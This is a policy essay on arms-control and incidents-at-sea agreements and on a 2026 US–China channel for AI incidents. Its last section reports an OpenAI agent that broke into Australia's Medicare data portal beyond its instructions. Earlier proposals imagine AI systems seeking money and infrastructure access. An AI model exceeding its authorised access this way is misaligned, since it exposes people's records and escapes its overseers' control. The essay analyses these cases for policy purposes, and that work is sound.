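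Most of the encounters happen near China, in waters where the two governments disagree about the law. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state controls fishing and other resources in an exclusive economic zone reaching up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. The United States holds that foreign militaries may operate and gather intelligence there freely, while China holds that its rights in the zone go beyond economic ones. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* presents the 1998 agreement as one way Washington deals with this dispute, alongside diplomatic protests and continued operations in the zone.

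Pedrozo thinks the two positions cannot be reconciled. He argues that the convention treats intelligence gathering separately from the threat or use of force. He also cites the Security Council's 1960 vote, by seven to two with two abstentions, against a Soviet proposal to declare the flight of an American U-2 spy plane an act of aggression. The vote is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the council could reject the charge of aggression without finding the flight legal. Moscow and Washington could settle their dispute over innocent passage partly because both wanted access to distant oceans.

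The Soviet Navy also followed American carriers around the world, so rules that made surveillance safer protected Soviet ships as well. For most of the period since 1998, surveillance between the United States and China was much more one-sided. American ships and planes patrolled off China, and China wanted them to leave. From China's point of view, safety rules protected these patrols and gave the United States less reason to stop them.

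Grieco's formula can express the difference. Suppose that avoiding a collision is worth 3 points to each country, and that safer surveillance gives the United States another 2 but takes 2 away from China. China gains 1 and the United States 5, so the agreement is worth 1 − 4k to China, where k is its sensitivity to the gap between their gains. China should sign only if k is below 0.25. The gap disappears between two navies that watch each other equally. If China lost more than 3 points from safer surveillance, it would refuse even if it did not care about American gains.

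Some American officers believe that Chinese crews create danger deliberately. Winkler quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the region, as saying that the crews had orders to be more aggressive. Paparo thought that Xi's government wanted "to create tense, uncomfortable situations" so that American and allied forces would go away. This is an opponent's reading of Chinese motives, though the treatment of the *Impeccable* fits it. If he is right, it is a mistake to review each incident as a lapse in seamanship, because the crews are doing what their superiors want.

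The meetings have also lost much of the privacy that let a Soviet admiral admit a pilot's mistake. Officers now often learn of an alleged violation from social media. Winkler doubts that any Chinese admiral would admit to bad flying after the publicity over a Chinese fighter's close approach to an American B-52 bomber in 2023.

### The argument over a full agreement

A *Washington Post* editorial in 2023 suggested that the time might be right for an incidents-at-sea agreement with China. Griffiths had already argued for something similar, although he cared more about building a working relationship between the navies than about the form of the document. He pointed to the 1967 collisions in the Sea of Japan. They did little more than dent the ships, but Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, said that future guidance to captains should include the possible use of weapons. Admiral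 Gorshkov replied that it was not hard to imagine what would happen if warships started shooting whenever they collided.

Griffiths also answers Paparo's point, arguing that a government that provokes an incident on purpose still needs the other side to understand the message and needs the incident to go no further than intended. His example is a fisheries dispute in 1994–95, when Canadian and Spanish warships confronted each other while their admirals stayed in almost constant contact. But those admirals knew each other through NATO, and as allies they had a degree of trust that American and Chinese officers lack.

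In 2012 Pedrozo opposed an agreement. He argued that it would treat the Chinese navy as the equal of the American one, which it was not, and that the added prestige might win it a larger share of China's defence budget, of which it already received more than a third. His objection is weaker now that China has built the largest navy in the world by number of ships. He also saw the prestige as a drawback, but prestige had helped to keep the Soviet Navy committed to its agreement.

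His point about civilian vessels is much stronger. He writes that law-enforcement ships, fishing trawlers and small cargo ships carry out most of the harassment, and an agreement between navies would not bind them. The American–Soviet protocol of 1973 does not solve this, because it protected civilian ships from mock attacks but did not address harassment by them.

Pedrozo also considered new rules unnecessary because international rules against collisions already existed. Winkler largely agrees that the rules exist, but still favours a higher-level agreement. The 1972 agreement bound the US and Soviet governments, but only the defence ministries signed the agreements with China. Winkler thinks this helps explain why Beijing has felt free to suspend contact, usually over Taiwan. An agreement between presidents would make a suspension more embarrassing, but might not prevent one, since China's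 central leadership would sign it and also ordered the earlier suspensions.

A new text would therefore add little unless it covered coast guards and fishing fleets, or made the meetings harder to cancel. Even without these changes, the existing meetings can be useful. A Chinese military expert told the state-run Global Times, in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), that regular talks could reduce miscalculation and friction. Colonel Francis had argued much the same from the American side. Neither gave figures on unsafe encounters, so their agreement mainly shows that both militaries think the meetings are worth attending. The sessions cost little, and officers who have already met may find it easier to talk after the next collision.

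### The crisis-communication memorandum of 2026

By 2026 the meetings were regular again. CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, reported that the working group met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May. In September, Xi paid a state visit to Washington. According to the Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The list also includes a separate channel for AI incidents. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), noted that the Chinese statement gave few details. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability between the two countries less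 dependent on their leaders.

Officials from both militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which relays the American account, they considered additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) counts this as the group's fourth meeting. In mid-November the *South China Morning Post* reported, according to a summary in the Russian magazine *Profil*, that the two sides were trying to reach an agreement before their leaders met in Shenzhen. Disagreements within the American administration were slowing the talks, so Beijing is not always the reluctant party.

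Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the large disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. From 18 to 20 November the maritime officers held their yearly session in Shanghai, where they reviewed how the 2014 rules had worked over the past year and set the agenda for 2027. The Chinese navy's statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026), does not mention a signed memorandum. The Chinese list of September's results also does not specify whether the memorandum will oblige either side to answer when the other calls.

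## What the agreements that held have in common

The American experience with China shows that copying parts of the 1972 naval agreement was not enough. Comparing the six cases helps to show which features mattered, but with so few cases, five of them between the same two governments, it is easier to rule out explanations than to prove one.

| | Hotline | Incidents at Sea | ABM Treaty and SALT | Codes of 1972–73 | INF Treaty | US–China maritime agreement |
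|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gains** | Small, nearly equal | Moderate, nearly equal | Large; each side led on a different count | Disputed from the start | Large; Moscow gave up more missiles | Moderate, mostly American |
| **Loss if the other side cheats** | An unanswered message | A collision | Small unless cheating continued for years | Influence in a third country | Serious, but long-range missiles still deterred war | A collision |
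| **How cheating is noticed** | No reply comes | The other crew sees it | Satellites and radars | No agreed test | Inspectors and satellites | The other crew sees it, but civilian boats are deniable |
| **Secrets that verification exposes** | None | Almost none | Little beyond what satellites already saw | None | Some, at missile plants and bases | Almost none |
| **Who runs it** | Trained operators | Naval officers | A joint commission | The leaders | Inspection agencies | Officers, whose governments can cancel |
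| **Precision** | Exact on equipment, silent on when to call | Specific acts banned, distances left open | Exact numbers, some terms undefined | Vague | Exact | No rules for captains until 2014 |
| **How long it lasted** | Since 1963 | Since 1972 | ABM Treaty 30 years, SALT limits 14 | Little restraint by October 1973 | 31 years, with inspections for 13 | Since 1998, with breaks |

The agreements that lasted suggest eight features that might explain their success:

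- equal gains, or gains that the two sides do not have to divide, such as an avoided accident;
- a small loss if the other side cheats;
- conduct that the other side can observe;
- a narrow subject;
- professionals in charge of the daily work;
- regular reviews;
- a recent scare;
- rough parity, or inequalities that the two sides can trade against each other.

### Testing the features

Lasting agreements did not always bring equal gains. The Interim Agreement allowed the United States fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union, but the United States had a lead in warheads, which it valued. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more missiles than the United States, but it also removed the Pershing II, which the Soviet Union wanted. Trades like these can also win over officials who want different things from a treaty, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* finds that successful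 limits have served several purposes at once.

Parity seems to have mattered only for limits on weapons. Moscow refused to freeze missile numbers in 1964 because it was behind, but it had accepted the hotline a year earlier, when it was also behind.

Governments can also agree to leave things as they are, which avoids the question of who gains more. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1964–66. The United States was planning a nuclear-armed NATO force, which the Soviet Union feared would bring West Germany closer to having its own bomb. Washington dropped the plan, and Moscow accepted the existing arrangements for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The text they agreed on in November 1966 became the first article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty almost word for word. McDonnell concludes that cooperation between great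 powers usually preserves the existing balance and so brings modest results, with the INF Treaty a rare exception.

The ABM and INF treaties each lasted three decades, even though a rival could have gained a real military advantage by cheating. They needed much more verification than the hotline did. Low stakes can also make an agreement easier to abandon, because a government that would lose little if its rival stopped cooperating may lose just as little by stopping itself. China could suspend the maritime talks to show displeasure over Taiwan partly because it lost little by doing so.

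Agreements have held better when they limited conduct that the other side could observe. Under the codes of 1972–73, neither government could show that the other had sought an unfair advantage, and the codes restrained almost nobody. The two governments had earlier met the same problem with nuclear tests. They discussed a complete ban for six years but could not agree on how many inspections to allow or how to conduct them. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that each side could easily detect a new atmospheric test and respond with one of its own.

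Detection did not guarantee compliance, though. American intelligence found both the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile, and Russia kept the missile.

The test ban also shows the value of a narrow subject. The codes were broad and failed, and the Concert of Europe, also broad, worked well for only about seven years. *U.S.-Soviet Security Cooperation* (George, Farley and Dallin, 1988) collects 21 case studies, including failures, and starts from the hypothesis that both governments had a strong interest in controlling the costs and risks of their rivalry. It suggests that both might also have wanted a more orderly relationship in the long run, but had vague and partly conflicting ideas about its rules. This helps explain why the two navies could agree on searchlights when their leaders could not agree on what restraint meant in Egypt. But a narrow agreement can push competition elsewhere,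 as SALT did by limiting launchers but not warheads.

Professional management and regular reviews helped agreements survive, but neither was essential. The hotline has no yearly review, although its hourly test messages partly serve the same purpose. Gorbachev overruled Soviet generals who opposed important parts of the INF Treaty. Professional management was not enough on its own either, since officers ran the US–China talks but could not stop Beijing from cancelling them. The naval reviews of the 1980s worked because both governments let their admirals keep meeting.

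A recent scare is the least reliable of the eight. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis by eight months, but the SALT talks opened seven years after it, and the EP-3 collision of 2001 produced no new rules for 13 years. A scare seems to help when it leaves both sides worried about the same thing. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, made Washington and Moscow both fear that many more countries would get the bomb. After the EP-3 collision, the United States wanted to make its patrols safer, while China wanted them to stop.

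Every agreement in the table that lasted without long breaks covered conduct that the other side could check and addressed a danger that both governments wanted to reduce. The second requirement is easier to meet than Jervis's four conditions for a security regime, because the governments have to agree about only one danger. Checking takes no extra effort when a ship's crew can see a violation from its own deck, but missiles in a factory are harder to check.

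### Why arms control is so rare

Arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreeing to stop. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this explanation is incomplete, because a government can prove it is complying by letting in enough inspectors. If inspections revealed only whether a government was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspecting side would know about a violation at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement.

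Inspectors sent to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. An agreement's inspections therefore must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or start an arms race.

A simplified example shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 10 to each of two countries. The inspected country would get 30 if it cheated undetected and nothing if it was caught. It will comply only if its chance of being caught is at least two in three, because a one-in-three chance of 30 is worth 10. The other country has a 40 percent chance of catching a violation by satellite, so inspectors have to raise the total chance to at least two in three.

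Without inspectors, an attack would be worth 4 to the inspecting country. If every additional 10 percentage points of detection adds 1 to that value, the attack is worth about 6.7 at the required level of detection, and the country still prefers the agreement, which is worth 10. If every 10 percentage points adds 3 instead, the attack is worth 10 at a detection rate of 60 percent and 12 at two in three, so no level of inspection satisfies both countries.

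The countries could avoid this problem with better satellites. A 70 percent chance of catching a violation would make inspectors unnecessary. They could also choose a subject on which they would gain less by cheating. If successful cheating were worth only 20, a 50 percent detection rate would be enough, and an attack would be worth only 7.

Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none. The INF Treaty's ban was easier to check than a ceiling would have been, and a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war because both countries still had thousands of long-range warheads.

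The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the theory well. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They reached no agreement on air forces, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have monitored this. Britain feared that inspectors would learn how low its stocks of war material were. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers worried that France would stop believing British promises to defend it.

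In Iraq after 1991, the conflict between the two requirements contributed to a war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that handled both weapons secrets and his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took this obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

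The superpowers avoided the problem in most of their agreements by choosing subjects that needed no inspectors. When they did accept inspectors, in the INF Treaty, both had to change their minds about how dangerous inspections were. American officials mocked their own earlier demand for access "anytime, anywhere" as the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let inspectors into a breakfast-cereal factory. Coe and Vaynman describe a Politburo meeting in August 1986 at which Marshal Akhromeyev objected that inspections of Soviet forces in Europe would expose their weakness and disorganisation. The political leaders outvoted him because they had decided that inspectors would mostly embarrass the military, with little effect on the balance of power.

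The theory is also hard to test with this evidence. The main sign that inspections had become less dangerous is that leaders said so, and leaders who badly want a treaty have reason to say it. Gorbachev's aims may therefore explain both the new assessment and the treaty. The comparison between the failed freeze of 1964 and SALT I has a similar weakness. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different results to satellites but acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union behind. By 1972 monitoring had become easier and the Soviet Union was less far behind, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Still, the theory is a better explanation than Soviet numerical inferiority for why SALT limited launchers instead of missiles.

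Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could inspect each government and report only whether it was complying. Both sides would have to trust that party to be impartial and to keep spies out. The UN inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be neutral, but US intelligence used their inspections to spy on the Iraqi government.

### A long future makes the terms matter more

McDonnell adds that leaders must also think in years or decades and forgo easy gains for an agreement to succeed. Fearon accepts that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce, but argues that it also makes governments bargain harder. They will have to live with the terms for longer, so it is worth waiting for better ones.

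In his model, two governments choose between two deals, each favouring one of them. Both deals are better than none, but each government holds out in the hope that the other will give way. Once they agree, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If neither gives way at the start, the average wait is:

T = D / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)]

D is the difference between the two deals, on a scale where the benefit to be divided is 1 a year. The two sides lose c₁ and c₂ respectively in a year without agreement, and r is the rate at which both discount the future. In one of Fearon's examples, D is 1, c₁ and c₂ are each 5, and r is 10 percent, which gives an average wait of one year. If the governments care more about the future, so that r is only 5 percent, the average wait doubles to two years. But the same change makes a deal easier to enforce, because it can survive twice as long a delay in detecting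 violations.

The model allows only two possible deals. Real negotiators can compromise between them, and Fearon admits that bargaining theory gives no clear prediction when they can. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the same conflict between the benefits both sides would share and each side's desire for the best terms. It traces the idea to Thomas Schelling.

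American policy in the 1950s fits the model. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power "which should not be cheaply relinquished". He knew the arms race was expensive but expected Moscow to give way first.

The model may also explain why Congress accepted unequal numbers in the five-year Interim Agreement but demanded equality in any later treaty through the Jackson Amendment. The later treaty, SALT II, took seven years to sign. A shorter agreement gives each side less to lose from unfavorable terms, and a firm deadline gives negotiators more reason not to delay, as Nixon's planned visit to Moscow did for the naval negotiators.

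Fearon also thinks that scholars often mistake hard bargaining for a concern with relative gains. A government can demand a larger share simply because it wants more. Relative gains block an agreement only if a government fears that its rival will later use its larger share to threaten or extort it, and the two sides cannot divide the benefits in a way that keeps their power balanced. SALT meets the first condition more easily than trade disputes do, because it covered weapons.

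### Do governments sign only what costs them little?

If governments sign only agreements that they would have kept anyway, a good record of compliance proves little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states cooperate only as deeply as they expect to be able to enforce. According to Fearon, they noted that American–Soviet agreements had not dramatically changed either country's arms policy. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Success and Failure in Arms Control Negotiations* (1989) likewise observes that even useful treaties failed to curb the development of new weapons.

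Fearon accepts that governments rarely negotiate seriously about a deal they think they cannot enforce, so studies of negotiations will find less fear of cheating than exists. But if that fear were keeping governments from much more valuable agreements, he would expect their leaders to be unhappy about it and to be looking for better verification. He finds instead that Eisenhower's officials often preferred an arms build-up, and that the hardest arguments in SALT I were over which missiles to count and how many to allow.

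The objection that these agreements restricted little either country would otherwise have done is strongest against the SALT ceilings, which were high enough to let both countries add thousands of warheads. The ABM Treaty is harder to classify, because Congress might have refused to pay for more missile-defence sites anyway. The INF Treaty is the best counterexample, since the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, many of them nearly new, even if Gorbachev's fear of the United States had already begun to fade.

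Risk-reduction agreements should also not be judged by whether they changed weapons programmes. US and Soviet captains gave up little when they stopped aiming guns at each other, but neither navy had managed to stop the practice alone. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits the INF Treaty and several other agreements with making the competition more stable and predictable, which they could do without ending it. Countries may still not comply with an agreement that requires little of them, as the suspended talks with China show.

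### Are the failures missing?

Historians have more to say about a treaty that lasted 30 years than about a proposal that one side rejected in two weeks. If failed talks had the same features as successful ones, those features would not explain why some talks succeeded.

The best reply is to examine failures, several of which are well documented. At Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which each country would let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviet Union definitively rejected the proposal on 4 August. Open Skies would have exposed a great deal, and its gains were unbalanced because the Soviet Union would have given up far more secrecy than the United States, which was already an open society. Dulles supported it mainly to relieve public pressure for arms control while the United States kept building weapons.

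The halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958 is harder to classify. It was narrow, and it lasted nearly three years under two American presidents. But the two sides never agreed on how to verify a permanent ban, officials in Washington pressed to resume testing, and both governments competed for public approval. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. These two failures and the attempt to ban MIRVs mostly lacked the features that the lasting agreements had.

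McDonnell argues that the failed Open Skies proposal and the broken test halt did small and temporary damage, and that lessons from the test halt helped shape the narrower ban of 1963. An Open Skies agreement followed decades later, although it has since collapsed.

These cases still leave out subjects on which nobody made a serious offer. Fearon recommends following a whole issue over time, including the years without talks, instead of studying only the negotiations that took place. He does this for nuclear arms in the 1950s and 1960s and finds that poor monitoring prevented some agreements, but disagreement over terms was the larger obstacle.

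## A US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a standing channel through which either government can warn or question the other about an AI incident. Like the 1963 hotline, it would cost little and put no limits on either side's technology. But identifying who is responsible may be harder than it was under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, when a captain could see the ship steering at him. An official who finds an intruder in a government database may not be able to tell whether it is a spy, a criminal or a company's AI agent that has exceeded its instructions.

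### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to them. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had helped prepare for the talks by meeting unofficially since 2019, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. The official talks went poorly. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the choice of delegates. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The governments had not resumed the talks when Trump was preparing to visit Beijing in the spring of 2026.

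In November 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A SIPRI paper (2025) counts this as an agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander think it fell short of one, because neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. They say the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

Interest in talks revived after 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. China's foreign ministry then announced a government dialogue on AI, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

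On 20 September Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, the subject China most wanted to reopen. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI, but China did not say whether it accepted the proposal.

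Within a week it had accepted at least the basic idea. Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and both governments published their results over the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting by or in November.

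The texts do differ on what to call the technology. The American one uses "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred term for all AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House says both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text kept "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a message about an "SI incident" could easily alarm a reader who did not know the American usage.

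The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that Washington had tightened chip export restrictions just before the meeting.

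The next day Bessent announced a further result, an agreement that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but he also said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These promises are very different, since an uncrewed boat that rammed a patrol ship without orders would break the first but perhaps not the second. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

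### What is settled and what is not

Only the first two points in this table have the written support of both governments.

| Point | Who has stated it |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments, in writing |
| A communication channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing |
| Notices for incidents that count as national security events | Bessent, as a proposal |
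| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent, as something he expected |
| Keeping powerful models away from non-state actors | Bessent |
| Guarding together against the misuse of AI | Xi, at his September meeting with Trump |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent; the Chinese side spoke more generally of human control |

Berkowitz points out that the September announcement left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. *Incident reporting*, a policy proposal, offers a specific rule. Governments would have 48 hours to report any incident in which an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses of more than $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. This leaves little to judgement, but the $200,000 threshold is so low that an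 ordinary software failure at a bank could require the US to notify China. The rule might not require notice of a break-in that looked like espionage but did no damage.

The two governments have not announced who will staff the channel. The officials who negotiated it in Manhattan deal mainly with finance and trade, and they discussed tariffs in the same meetings. If they also run the channel, a trade dispute could easily interrupt it.

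Neither published text obliges anyone to reply, sets a time limit for replies, or gives a date for the channel to open. On 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is operating.

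### Five proposals

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposes an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on the Accident Measures Agreement, the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. The US and China would promise to discuss AI incidents over a new or existing hotline. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military needs to tell China quickly that the drone's actions are unintended. In another, China learns that an AI system from a third country's laboratory is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure.

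Ruhl also proposes that each side announce major training runs (the long computations that produce new models) and the deployment of new military AI systems. He compares this to the notice of missile launches agreed in 1971. The comparison is weak for training runs. A missile flying towards another country looks like an attack, and that country's radars will detect it anyway, so announcing the launch provides reassurance and reveals little. A training run does not look like an attack, and a rival may not know about it, so announcing one would reveal more than announcing a launch does and provide less reassurance.

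*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh's provisional recommendations from 2026, leaves out such announcements. The proposed channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts about incidents. It would cover dangers both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, and theft or misuse by non-state actors, and officials would keep it in use by exchanging regular messages between emergencies. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run it because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. The existing military telephone link also requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

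On the American side, they suggest the State Department, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests models with the leading American developers. The State Department has suitable experience from running the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center link with Moscow. On the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. Pairing diplomats with technical staff on both sides would avoid the mismatch of 2024.

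Elmgren and Koh's main political worry is that China would demand concessions in return for taking part. They answer that China will have less leverage if its leaders are as worried about AI as American leaders are. They see signs of this worry in Xi's warnings about technological loss of control and in China's 2025 emergency response plan, which puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This is reasonable evidence that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously, but not that they want to discuss their own accidents with Americans.

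A notification channel sends a message, but somebody also has to agree on what the messages mean and examine what went wrong afterwards. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body to do this. It would have four functions:

- developing shared definitions of AI risks and incidents;
- exchanging information routinely about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
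- setting the procedures for notifying each other of an incident;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing it.

A coordinating group would supervise subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and the two sides would introduce the structure in phases. Existing defence talks would cover military AI in the physical world. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, a surprising choice because China has repeatedly suspended those meetings. Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues can last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime talks support the more modest claim that a dialogue can restart after a suspension. Consultation after incidents may be the most valuable of the four functions, because it resembles the yearly reviews that led the American and Soviet navies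 to change their procedures.

Incidents involving drones and uncrewed boats are the most similar to those the 1972 US–Soviet naval rules were meant to prevent. According to Ruhl, the National Security Commission on AI, an American advisory body, proposed an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on those rules, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, developed the idea. Ruhl discloses that the fund he manages paid for the CNAS work. The only aircraft the 1972 rules covered were crewed military ones.

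CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) recommends rules about behaviour, because the other side can check it. A ship's crew can see a drone's position, movement, lights, markings and sometimes its weapons, but cannot easily tell whether a person is steering it, what it will do if someone comes too close, or even who owns it. Under the recommended rules, each side would keep its drones from endangering other aircraft, provide radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed vehicles where feasible, and avoid blinding the sensors that the other side's vehicles use for navigation. The study also recommends a way to signal that an operator has lost control of a vehicle.

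CNAS would begin with a declaration by the United States and its allies, then negotiate small additions through the maritime talks with China, and leave a fuller agreement until last. Its proposed ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles fails its own test of whether a rule can be verified, because it lists nuclear cargo among the things that nobody can readily verify. Either side could also exempt its vehicles from the other rules at any time. CNAS admits that governments might set these rules aside in a serious crisis, because shooting down a drone can send a warning without killing anyone. The rules would mainly prevent accidents in calmer periods.

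MacCarthy and Schonander think most such plans are too ambitious. In July 2026 they argued that the two governments should exchange technical methods without negotiating. They reject both a proposal to constrain AI capabilities and a more limited one for a crisis mechanism with "red lines". The talks would cover a short list of technical problems, including cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Export controls, Chinese access to American models and restrictions on open-source models would stay off the agenda. Each side would do what it thought sensible for its own reasons, as with the nuclear statement of 2024.

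This approach avoids arguments over who gives up more, which helps while mutual trust is so low. It also suits problems that each country can fix at home, such as how to test a model before release. It is less suited to an incident that crosses a border, because the country that suffers the damage needs facts that only the other country has. MacCarthy and Schonander allow for this to some extent by suggesting that the two countries might commit to contacting each other about urgent developments. In September the two governments agreed on a channel for such messages, which was somewhat more than MacCarthy and Schonander had thought realistic in July.

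### When an AI agent breaks into a foreign system

In June 2026 an agent from the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

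The United States and Australia are close allies with many ways to reach each other, so the lack of a government line cannot explain a delay of about three months. A line between governments is useful only once one of them knows something. Similar delays could occur if an American company's agent broke into a health insurance portal in China:

| Time since the break-in | The company | The American government | The Chinese government |
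|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Has a record of the agent's actions, which perhaps nobody has read | Knows nothing | May notice a strange login from a foreign data centre |
| Days | May find the problem and ask its lawyers whether to report it | Learns of it if the company reports it | Investigates, and may suspect American spies |
| Weeks or months | May publish an account | Decides whether to tell Beijing | Learns the cause from a notice, from the press or not at all |

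If the company didn't notice the break-in, it needs better monitoring. If it noticed and kept quiet, a legal duty to report would help. A channel between governments can speed up only the last step, in which Washington tells Beijing.

Some reporting duties already exist. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* describes a California law that requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", a New York law that gives them about 72 hours, and Chinese rules that require rapid reporting of serious incidents. A company might still argue that a break-in with minor effects was not serious enough to report. Elmgren and Koh's channel would have the same gap. They define an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response, and the Medicare breach probably would not qualify. Yet a similar breach in China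 could cause a diplomatic crisis without hurting anyone, because Chinese officials might take it for an attack.

If Washington did send Beijing a notice, it would need to include at least:

- the time of the break-in and the system that the agent entered;
- the task that someone had given the agent, and how the agent had departed from it;
- the records that the agent read, changed or copied, and where any copies are now;
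- whether the company has stopped the agent, and whether other copies could do the same thing;
- the name of a technical official who can answer questions.

Chinese officials would have good reasons to doubt such a notice. Health records are valuable to foreign intelligence services, and the notice's most important claim, that nobody ordered the break-in, is about intentions. The evidence would be in the company's own records, which it could have edited and would be reluctant to hand over. The long delay would also look suspicious.

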